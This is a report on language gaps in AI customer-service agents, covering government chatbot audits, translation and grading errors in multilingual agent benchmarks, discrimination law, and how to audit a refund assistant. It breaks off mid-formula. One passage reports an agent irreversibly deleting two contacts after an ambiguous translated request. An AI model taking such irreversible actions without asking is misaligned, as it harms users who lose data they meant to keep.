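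This chatbot gives preprogrammed responses, so the difference is not caused by how well a language model understands Spanish. Tests of the model behind an assistant would not detect it. A year earlier, after test calls to IRS phone lines, TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed Taxpayers May Not Receive the Service They Expect* (2025) recommended a Spanish option on every line.

### Figures that leave customers out

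A search found no company that publishes how often its AI agent grants, refuses, resolves or escalates requests in each language. It also found no court ruling or regulator's decision about a customer service agent that treated similar cases differently because of language. This doesn't show that such differences are rare. A customer who is refused in Tamil can't see what the agent would have decided in English, so they have little reason to complain about language.

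Published resolution rates would help only if companies counted everyone, and the IRS leaves some customers out of its figures. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) audits the same chatbot and the live chats with staff that customers can reach through it. TIGTA counted 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024, of which 54% ended without a resolution. The unresolved chats include 136,838 in which the customer left before reaching staff, which the IRS doesn't count. Without them, the unresolved share falls to 42%.

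If Spanish speakers gave up more often while waiting, the IRS's measure would not show it. The IRS also counts a chat as resolved when staff refer the taxpayer to another part of the agency, so a taxpayer who was referred can look the same in the records as one who got an answer. A company that counted escalations this way could report equal resolution rates in English and Korean even if far more Korean speakers had to start again with someone else.

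Records can also be wrong in simpler ways. The IRS system showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the limit is three. Staff sometimes closed a chat without recording an outcome, or recorded more than one. TIGTA warns that the 54% is therefore approximate. It is also a single figure for all taxpayers. The IRS had made live chat permanent in 2025 without measuring how well it worked. Before a company compares outcomes between languages, it needs to check that each request has exactly one recorded outcome.

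### Tax staff in English and French

Canadian government auditors tested human staff between February and May 2025 by making 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, and asking general questions about taxes and benefits. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that the calls showed no difference between English and French in waiting times, accuracy or completeness, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*.

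Callers in both languages often got wrong answers. Staff correctly answered only 17% of questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). When nearly all answers to a question are wrong, accuracy can't be much lower in one language than in the other. With so few calls, the auditors could also have missed a moderate difference. Counting each call once, the margin of error would be more than 10 percentage points even if the calls were split equally between the languages.

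The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it got two right. Other public AI tools got five right. Hogan pointed out that two in six was still better than callers could expect from staff on general questions, although six questions are too few for a firm comparison. The results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show whether replacing staff with a chatbot would preserve the equality between languages seen in the phone calls.

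The calls also don't show that human staff treat all customers equally. French is an official language of Canada, and the agency runs its contact centres to serve callers in both languages. Customers who speak a dialect that many people look down on may be treated worse. Research that Harvey and colleagues cite found that speakers of African American English in the United States are paid less and face more barriers to housing and medical care.

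## Errors that come from translation and automated grading

Most researchers who test agents in several languages translate an English task and have software or another language model grade the result. Mistakes in translation or grading can make an agent look worse in Tamil than it is, or hide a real difference between languages. The evidence on these mistakes comes from research questions, phone apps and reading tests rather than refund requests, but a company auditing a refund agent would probably use the same methods.

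### Translated tasks that no agent could pass

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated four English tests of agents into eleven languages, using Google Translate and a language model that improved its output. One was GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and reading files. Each question has one short answer, and software checks whether the agent's answer matches it. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 answered 47.4% of the questions correctly in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages.

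The team had some reason to attribute much of this loss to the agent. Native speakers checked 2,200 translations from the four tests and judged that 94.2% kept enough of the meaning to be answerable. When the team translated the GAIA questions back into English before giving them to the agent, its accuracy rose only to 42%.

In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists correct the same translations in five languages and found faults that these checks could miss. The answer to one question was CUB, the Olympic country code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key contained the word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered correctly would fail. Someone reading only the question can't notice this error, and translating the question back into English doesn't fix the key. Another translation was in Italian instead of German and gave away the answer.

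The linguists edited between 81% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the language. The table shows how three newer models did before and after the edits, averaged over Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese.

| Model | English | Machine translation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% |

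Gains in individual languages ranged from 10.9 points for GPT-5.4 in Portuguese to 32.7 for Claude in Hindi. On average, the corrections closed between 50% and 70% of each model's gap with English. The remaining gaps ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude in Arabic, so the translations did not account for the whole gap.

The faulty translations also hid progress. These models beat o1 by 19 to 32 points in English but by only 3 to 5 on the machine-translated questions, although the two studies covered different sets of languages. Even a strong agent fails a question whose answer key is wrong, so as agents improve, faults like this can make the gap between English and other languages look wider.

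Some of the gain may not come from correcting translation errors, because the linguists also adapted tasks to local users and adjusted their difficulty. A question about returning bottles on an American road trip became one about Korean roads and a Korean recycling scheme. The new question is more natural for a Korean user, but it is no longer a matched case because the facts have changed.

The most damaging faults were mismatches between a question and its answer key. After the tasks were corrected, Gemini's result changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on 67.9% of those the linguists had flagged for a mismatch, compared with 40.6% of those flagged for awkward phrasing. Awkward phrasing may matter less than the 40.6% suggests, because many tasks had several faults and some results would have changed on a repeat run anyway.

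### How much of a gap belongs to the agent

*OmnilingualGAIA2* estimates how much of a language gap comes from the agent, the translation and the grader. The language model Gemma 4 translated tasks on a simulated phone, with email, calendar and other apps, into ten languages. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on single attempts was 14 points lower outside English. An AI system examined a sample of Claude's failures, comparing them with successful English runs of the same tasks where available. The paper attributes 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. If those shares apply directly to the 14-point gap, about 8 points came from the agent, 5 from translation and 1 from grading. Five people reviewed 140 of the AI system's classifications and agreed with 128.

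Translation errors caused 59% of Claude's failures on tasks that it solved in English but never in the other language, compared with only 12% on tasks that it sometimes solved in the other language. This difference makes sense because a mistranslation is present on every run, while the agent's own mistakes vary between runs. It also complicates the use of repeated runs to separate the effect of language from noise. An auditor should most suspect the translation when a decision reverses every time the language changes, even though such a reversal looks like the clearest evidence of unequal treatment.

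The choice of translator also affects the results. When the team replaced Gemma's translations with weaker ones by a Qwen model, the success rates of two agents fell by about 4 points each.

Some of the faulty translations were plain mistakes. One request was for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" as "job titles", so Claude looked for the wrong thing and found nothing.

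Other cases are harder to classify. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but there are two such contacts. In English, the singular shows that the user expects only one, and Claude asked for clarification in all three runs. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't require a plural ending, so the translated request could refer to one contact or several. Claude failed every run in these languages because it deleted both contacts, which it couldn't undo.

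The team counts this as a translation error, but a native speaker might write the same sentence. A customer with two recent orders who asks in Japanese to cancel "my order" could have both canceled. In any language, the agent should ask before making a change it can't reverse. Part of the 35% may therefore reflect a real risk to customers, while the 55% includes some harmless mistakes that the agent had corrected. The split is a rough estimate for one agent, so a company can't just subtract a third from its own language gap.

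### Translations that make a test too easy

Translation can also hide a gap. In their work on confidence thresholds, Du and colleagues gave 25 decision models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. They took the questions from Belebele, which tests understanding of short passages, and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

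| Test | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

The models did better on tests translated by a language model than on the human translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant. On the Tamil passages, the apparent loss compared with English was 15.3 points with the human translations but only 6.2 with the language model's.

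Du and colleagues think the language model stayed closer to the English wording, which made the text easier for other models to understand. The human translators may instead have made more mistakes. The comparison doesn't rule this out, and it covers only two tests and one translator. But if Du and colleagues are right, a company that has a language model translate English complaints into Tamil will be testing its agent on unusually easy Tamil. Customers who write their own messages could get worse decisions than the audit suggests.

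### Why both effects can be true

A single test can contain errors that lower scores and wording that raises them:

measured gap = real gap + loss from translation errors − gain from easier wording

Suppose an agent does 8 points worse with real Tamil customers. If translation errors lower its test score by 5 points and easier wording raises it by 6, the measured gap is 7 points, which is close to the true gap only because the two effects nearly cancel. Correcting the translation errors without making the wording more natural would reduce the measured gap to 2 points, further from the true 8.

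The type of task probably affects which error is larger. A GAIA question can take many steps and requires an exact answer, so one mistranslated name can cause a failure. Belebele and XNLI offer a few options, so a clumsily translated word often doesn't affect the result, and the answer key only records which option is correct, so translation can't change it. Hofman and colleagues saw an average drop of about 12 points on GAIA but almost none on tests of maths and programming, where much of the text is formulas or code. The difference could come from the agent or the translator, since both have more chances to make mistakes when more of the text is translated.

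Translation quality matters too. Across all of Du and colleagues' matched questions, accuracy fell by 5.3 points on machine translations made by the tests' original creators, 4.1 on human translations and 0.6 on translations Du's team made with a language model. These averages cover different tasks and languages, so they are less reliable than the paired comparison.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error. This estimate accounts for faults in the English text and for whether the model could answer the English version. Translation errors can be easy to overlook. In a Danish question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time, and in a Slovenian one, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong.

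Errors of this kind shifted the models' scores more than their ranking. An imperfect test may therefore still help a company choose between two models, but not measure how far either falls behind in Slovenian. Automated translation checks would not be enough to fix this. The best of the five checkers that Thellmann and colleagues tried found only 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked, though an error counted as found only if the passage the checker marked closely overlapped the translators'.

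### When a language model does the grading

Tests often use a judge model to check whether the agent followed the rules in a conversation. Its verdict can depend on the language the rules are written in, even when the conversation stays the same.

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six inexpensive models check emotional-support conversations against 12 rules, such as asking about a person's situation before giving advice. Switching a rule between Korean and English changed 10.8% of verdicts for simple affirmative rules and about 15% for rules with a negation, condition or exception. Rephrasing a rule without changing its meaning had a similar effect, changing 14–15% of verdicts in Korean and 11–12% in English.

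In one case, the Korean rule said that a counsellor must not finish without summarizing the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had given a summary, but then ruled that this broke the rule. The error would be obvious only to someone who compared the verdict with the facts the model had noted. Refund policies often use the same kind of phrasing, such as "no refund unless the item arrived damaged".

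Consistency varied widely among the judges. In Han and Kim's constructed cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its verdict on 3.8% of the pairs of equivalent Korean rules, compared with 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. But Claude had written the rules and the test cases, which may have given Claude models an advantage. No humans graded the conversations, so the study can't show which verdicts were right.

Changing the language of the material has a similar effect. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) asked four judge models which of two answers followed an instruction better. Translating everything into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7–14.4% of their preferences. All four judges were most accurate in English. But when they compared a good answer with its own Chinese translation, they usually called it a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Even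 in English, swapping the order of the two answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's preferences.

The study closest to customer service is *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, by Chung and Freienthal (2026), two researchers at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. They had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same kinds of scenarios. They then had GPT-5-mini grade the conversations and checked whether it ranked the models similarly in each language. The rankings for grammar and fluency were mostly stable across languages, but the reported correlations for coherence were near zero. They conclude that LLM judges can't be relied on to assess whole conversations in a new language without local calibration.

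The study's own scores fit that conclusion poorly. Ranking the six models by average coherence score gives almost the same order in all three languages, with correlations of 0.8 or more. The models may also have written less coherent conversations in some languages. Native speakers rated only the Estonian conversations, and their agreement on coherence was modest. The study is therefore weak evidence that a judge's standards change with the language.

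### Judge models compared with people

Government AI safety institutes have compared judge models with human graders in more languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 responded acceptably to risky requests, such as attempts to obtain private information. The judge model's labels differed from the human graders' by more than 5% in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

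The most common disagreement was over responses that started with a warning but then gave harmful information. People marked these responses as unacceptable, while the judge often accepted them. A judge could make a similar mistake with a refund request if it gave too much weight to an agent's sympathetic opening and missed the refusal at the end.

Even an accurately translated test case can have a different correct answer from the original. The Canadian team pointed out that one request about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. A grader can likewise misjudge a translated refund case by assuming a different country's rules.

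The institutes then tested two tool-using agents on tasks involving fraud and private information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). An agent could pass by refusing to commit fraud, for example, or by completing a harmless task without leaking a password. English had a slight lead overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but only one of the two agents did better in English, and the results showed no consistent pattern by language. Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language once, so the margin of error for its pass rate in each language is up to about 8 percentage points either way.

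Automated judges and people disagreed more when grading agents than when grading the earlier conversations, although the two exercises used different tasks and models. One judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. An auditor who relied on the judges could therefore find a difference between Telugu and Mandarin that came entirely from the grading.

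Human grading doesn't fully solve this problem. Different people graded different languages, and some were more likely than others to mark a task as impossible to assess, so part of any difference between languages could come from the graders. Some failures came from translation, for instance when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to recognize it.

### Effects on a refund audit

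Suppose a company tests its agent on 1,000 matched refund requests in English and Tamil. If 40 of the Tamil translations change an important fact, such as turning "it arrived broken" into "it broke", the audit could show a flip rate of 4% even if the agent applied the policy perfectly in both languages. Running the cases again wouldn't help, because the translations would still contain the same errors. Asking a model to look for changed facts would help only partly, since the two models that checked Priest's reworded complaints rarely flagged the same ones.

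Translations that are too easy have the opposite effect. The agent may understand all 1,000 Tamil requests because they follow the English sentence by sentence, but misread a real customer who uses local expressions or types Tamil in Latin letters. A low flip rate would then be accurate for the translated requests but not for the company's customers.

Grading errors can reverse a result. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 refund requests in each language and grants 600 in English and 570 in Tamil. If the judge model misclassifies 2% of the English refusals and 10% of the Tamil refusals as refunds, it will count 608 refunds in English and 613 in Tamil. The audit would then show Tamil speakers doing slightly better, although they received 30 fewer refunds.

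Comparing the decisions recorded in the company's database avoids most of these errors. A refund of $54.04 looks the same in the records whatever language the customer used, so no model has to interpret the agent's reply. The auditor doesn't need a translated answer key, because they only check whether the English and Tamil versions got the same decision. Comparing only the final records also avoids penalizing harmless corrections, but the auditor still has to read the conversations that left the records unchanged.

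The database can't show whether a request was mistranslated. If the customer asks to return a pet bed in the English version and an office chair in the Tamil version, the records will correctly show two different refunds. Someone who knows both languages has to compare the requests.

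## When a difference between languages is unfair or unlawful

An audit that avoids errors in translation and grading can show that an agent decides Tamil and English requests differently, but not whether the difference is unfair or unlawful. Some differences have a good reason, and some that don't are still legal.

### Differences with a good reason

Consumer rights usually depend on where the customer lives. EU law generally gives a customer in France 14 days to change their mind and return a lamp bought online. US federal law has no general equivalent, so a customer in Ohio depends on the shop's policy. If an agent accepts the French customer's return on day ten and refuses the American's, both decisions may be correct.

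But the reason for the difference is the customer's country, not their language. A French speaker in Ohio has the same rights as their neighbours, and an English speaker in Lyon can return the lamp. An agent that guesses the country from the language will apply the wrong country's rules to both customers.

A missing fact can also justify a different decision. Suppose the shop refunds lamps that arrived broken but not lamps that broke later. If one customer writes in English that the lamp arrived broken and another writes in Tamil only that it is broken, the agent should ask the second customer when the lamp broke before approving a refund.

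The hard case is an agent that asks a less useful question in one language than in another. Suppose neither customer mentions when the lamp broke. In English, the agent asks whether it was already broken when the customer opened the box, and the customer says yes. In Tamil, the agent asks "What is wrong with the lamp?", and the customer replies that the glass is cracked. The agent then refunds the English speaker and refuses the Tamil speaker, because nothing in the Tamil conversation shows that the lamp arrived broken.

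Both customers knew the decisive fact, and both answered the question the agent asked them. The fact is missing from the refused customer's transcript because of how the agent worded its question. The refusal follows the policy on the facts in that transcript, but the company can't use the missing fact to justify it. A fair comparison starts from what the customers know rather than what the transcripts contain.

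A company could reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for what a customer forgot to say if the agent asked clearly in both languages and the Tamil speaker ignored the question. To find out whether that happened, somebody who reads Tamil has to check the agent's question as well as the customer's answer.

### Losing as a group and losing by chance

Speakers of a language can complain that decisions go against them more often as a group. An individual can also complain that a decision was arbitrary because it depended on something irrelevant to the request. In the invented table of 1,000 refund requests, the group complaint is about the net difference of ten approvals, and the individual complaint is about all ninety changed decisions.

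An agent can treat a language group unequally without being arbitrary, for example by refusing every request in Tamil. It can also be arbitrary while treating all languages equally, if it decides every request by coin toss. The problem in the reworded bank complaints is mostly arbitrariness, since the gaps between groups were much smaller than the flip rates.

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong anyone just by being arbitrary. Human decision-makers also use odd criteria, but a person rejected by one can try another. The moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same person can then be rejected everywhere for no good reason. Comparing groups may not reveal this, since a system can be fair between groups and still repeatedly misjudge the same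 individuals.

If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of one another, all three will reject only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and it repeats its mistakes, all three will reject the same 100 in 1,000. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such systems, so that the same people aren't always rejected.

Their argument fits loans better than refunds. A lender usually doesn't owe anybody a loan, but a shop's refund policy entitles the customer to the money. Refusing a valid refund therefore wrongs the customer even if every other shop's agent would have decided correctly, and the customer can't take the claim to another shop. Adding randomness to the decisions would only spread the wrongful refusals among more people. The argument is stronger for goodwill payments, which shops don't owe to anyone. If most shops used the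 same model and it misread a Tamil phrase, some people would rarely get such a payment from any shop.

### What the four-fifths rule was made for

Audits of AI systems often treat an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 as a pass mark. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but they meant the threshold as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring and promotion procedures that needed a closer look.

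A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove that an agent is fair. Suppose it grants 95% of refund requests in English and 80% in Tamil. The ratio is 0.84, but the agent refuses Tamil requests four times as often, 20% of the time compared with 5%. With 10,000 matched requests in each language, that is 1,500 more refusals in Tamil. Under the guidelines, a difference can still count as adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.80, if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

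A ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove that a practice is illegal either. Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, allows claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains how such a claim proceeds. The worker has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

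The same opinion, which this office of the US Justice Department issued to the EEOC on June 9, 2026, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objects mainly that they push employers to make decisions based on race to keep results even across racial groups. It cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam. The department could either keep the results and risk a lawsuit or throw them out because of race.

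That objection is much weaker against fixing an agent that misreads Tamil, because better comprehension takes nothing away from English speakers and the company doesn't need to aim for any particular approval rate. Matched cases also provide the kind of evidence about causation that the opinion requires, because the two versions of each case differ only in language.

The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. But the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Rescission wouldn't change how the ratio is calculated, but companies that use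 0.80 as a pass mark would have even less official support for it.

### Language and national origin in US law

The main US federal laws against discrimination in employment, credit and federally funded programmes list national origin as a protected characteristic, but not language, so a customer has to argue that language stands in for national origin. A speaker of African American English would more naturally argue that dialect stands in for race.

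Courts have only partly accepted the link between language and national origin. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld a Texas lumber company's rule against speaking Spanish at work, partly because the employee the company had fired was bilingual and could have spoken English. The court recognized that for someone who speaks only one language, that language might be as unchangeable as skin colour. A customer who speaks only Tamil therefore has a better argument that they were discriminated against than one who also speaks fluent English.

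The EEOC's guidelines on national origin cover a group's linguistic characteristics, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the commission plans to withdraw its guidance on the subject. The plan doesn't itself change the law.

Proving intent is another obstacle, because if an agent refuses more requests in Tamil, probably nobody at the company intended it. Disparate-impact claims don't require proof of intent, so they are the most natural way to challenge an AI agent. However, an executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

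### Credit, public benefits and ordinary refunds

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination based on national origin, race and other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists servicing and collection along with loan applications and denials, so the law may cover some credit card disputes as well as lending decisions. It doesn't cover an ordinary refund in a shop.

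For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements this law, recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. A lender still breaks the rule if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally disadvantage a protected group, for example by rejecting applications in poor English to keep out immigrants.

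In the loan experiment described earlier, some models favoured applications in flawless English. If a lender used such a model without wanting this result, an applicant would have had an argument under the old rule but probably not under the new one. The outcome is less clear if the lender discovered the gap in an audit and kept using the model. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court distinguishes intending a harm from foreseeing it.

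The CFPB bases the change mainly on the statute's wording, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and, in the bureau's view, doesn't mention effects. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices. Many of them also consider the effects test especially important for AI, where discrimination can be hard to trace to a person's decision. The CFPB responds that the test may lead lenders to consider race and may discourage them from trying new methods.

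The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the change on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second such lawsuit.

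State law may be stricter. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but the mortgage industry has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

For public benefits, the main federal law is Title VI, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco had violated Title VI by teaching Chinese-speaking pupils in English without helping them learn the language. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Court ended private lawsuits based only on a policy's effects, known as disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.

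The government also revoked a separate policy on access in March 2025, through an executive order that made English the country's official language. The earlier policy, an executive order from 2000, had directed agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services, and to help the organisations they fund do the same. Agencies may still offer services in other languages, so a benefits office can keep its Tamil chatbot.

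Federal law gives customers little protection against language discrimination in ordinary refunds. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, bans racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, but customers must prove intent. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act goes further by barring businesses from denying equal service because of a customer's "primary language." It doesn't require a shop to offer service in Tamil, but a shop that does would be clearly open to a lawsuit if its policy was to give Tamil speakers smaller refunds. An unintended gap would be harder to challenge, because claims under the Unruh Act also generally require intentional discrimination.

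### The EU Charter and the AI Act

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on several grounds, including language. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has also allowed individuals to rely on Article 21 against private organisations, but in areas that other EU law already covers, such as religious discrimination in employment. No EU directive contains a general ban on language discrimination by shops, so a customer would probably struggle to rely on Article 21 in a dispute over a refund.

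The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to shops. It bans neutral practices that, even unintentionally, put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without good justification. A Tamil speaker could argue that worse decisions in Tamil fit this description. However, the EU's Court of Justice has read "ethnic origin" narrowly. In a 2017 case, a Danish lender asked a borrower born outside the EU for extra identification, and the court held that country of birth alone was not enough to show ethnic discrimination.

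The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems with uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. It also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that decide ordinary refunds.

Whether the list covers an agent depends on what the agent does, not on what kind of company runs it. The list doesn't cover a shop's refund agent, but it could cover an agent that assesses whether the same customer may pay in instalments. For insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not the payment of claims in general. It may not cover a chatbot that only explains a public benefit, but it does cover one that decides applications for the authority.

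Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Because the Charter names language, they have good reason to include it in these checks. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a public body can use an agent to decide benefits without meeting these duties, although existing laws against discrimination still apply.

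### Laws that require service in a language

Spain's customer service law, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), gives customers some choice of language. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) explains in a guide for insurers that companies must accept complaints in Spanish and in the co-official language of any region where they serve customers, so a customer in Barcelona can complain in Catalan. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from a certification company, lists large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, transport and banking among those covered. Covered companies must also offer human assistance, and have until December 28, 2026 to comply.

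This language rule covers only how customers can complain. A company could take every complaint in Catalan and still have an agent that rejects them more often than complaints in other languages. Spain's 2022 general equality law is more relevant to that problem because it lists language as a protected characteristic and covers goods and services offered to the public.

Quebec also has both kinds of law. Its Charter of the French Language gives consumers the right to service in French, so a shop there can't respond to poor results in French by offering its agent only in English. Quebec's human rights charter bans discrimination based on language, which could also protect an English or Tamil speaker. Neither Spain nor Quebec requires shops in general to serve customers in Tamil, but a shop that chooses to do so may break the law if its agent treats Tamil speakers worse than other customers.

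## How to audit an assistant and detect drift

Suppose a shop's refund assistant serves customers in English, Tamil, Korean and Spanish. An auditor can test whether it decides requests the same way in all four languages by combining Priest's design for reworded complaints with the method Harvey and colleagues used on Rufus.

### Choosing and writing the cases

The auditor should test the assistant that customers use, connected to a copy of the shop's database so the tests don't pay out real money. Harvey and colleagues suggest testing an imitation of the product only for auditors who can't run enough tests on the real one. Those auditors need to know which model the product runs on and what instructions it has, and they should still compare the imitation with the real product on a small set of prompts.

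About half of the cases should lie near the policy's boundary, such as returns on days 29 to 31 of a 30-day period or faults that customers reported late. Language and chance are most likely to change these decisions. The other half should be clear, because clear cases reveal failures unrelated to the policy, such as a name lookup that doesn't find the customer.

The auditor should choose borderline cases by their facts before running any of them, rather than run the assistant and keep the cases it decides inconsistently. For *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 310 refund and claim requests and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one, two or three of four attempts. Only 14 of those 65 were borderline for GPT-5.6 Luna. Requests that are borderline for an assistant in English could likewise be clear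 approvals or clear denials in Tamil.

A test with so many borderline cases overstates how often customers encounter a problem. If 12% of borderline decisions and 2% of clear ones differ between English and Tamil, the flip rate is 7% in a test split evenly between the two. If only a tenth of the shop's real requests are borderline, the rate for its customers is 3%. The auditor should report both figures.

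Native speakers should write each version in their own words from a fact sheet. The sheet lists what the customer says at the start and what they reveal only if the assistant asks. If a shop can afford only translations, native speakers should check them. Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers review 167 to 254 passages in each language of their Southeast Asian benchmark. The researchers set a limit on major errors, meaning those that could change the correct action, and accepted a language if it stayed within that limit. For Indonesian the limit was 7 in 254, or 2.8%, and reviewers found two.

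That tolerance is too high for a refund audit, because translations that change the facts in 2.8% of cases could create or hide most of a 3-point gap. Someone who reads both languages should check every case without knowing what the assistant decided. A reviewer who checks only the cases with different decisions will miss translation errors that made the decisions match.

Everything else stays the same in every version, including the order history, the policy, the date and the customer's country. The auditor also has to erase the assistant's memory between runs, so that its decision about the English version can't affect its decision about the Tamil one.

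An audit needs positive controls in all four languages, meaning cases with a change that should alter the decision. In one set, the purchase moves from day 10 to day 60, which appears in the order records. In another, the customer says they dropped the lamp rather than that it arrived broken, so the assistant has to understand the message. If only the English decisions change in the second set, the assistant is probably missing information in the Tamil messages. A model that checks translations needs a similar test. Priest counted a checking model's verdicts only if it caught at least 80% of the deliberate changes.

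### Running the test and reporting the results

The auditor should run each version at least three times, choosing in advance which run to use for comparing languages. All the runs are used to measure how much results vary when the same version is repeated. With so many conversations, a language model will probably have to play the customer, so someone also has to check that it revealed the same facts in every language.

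Approvals alone leave out a lot, so the auditor should record more than that for each run:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Decision: granted, partly granted, refused, escalated or none | Customers who never got an answer |
| Amount paid | Smaller refunds behind equal approval rates |
| Result of the identity check | Requests that failed before the assistant applied the policy |
| Number of turns and tool calls | Longer waits, or a limit on steps that cuts some cases short |
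| Questions the assistant asked | Refusals that follow from a vaguer question in one language |

The results should give the group gap and the flip rate separately. For Tamil, they might read: "The assistant's approval rate was 3 percentage points lower in Tamil than in English (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The assistant decided 7% of cases differently in the two languages. Repeating a case in the same language changed the decision 4% of the time on average, so we attribute the remaining 3 percentage points to language."

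### How many cases

The number of cases depends on the gap the shop wants to be able to detect and on how often decisions flip. Suppose the assistant approves 5% of cases only in English and 2% only in Tamil. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, a web page on sample sizes, gives a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987 for McNemar's test. With a for the 5% and b for the 2%, it is

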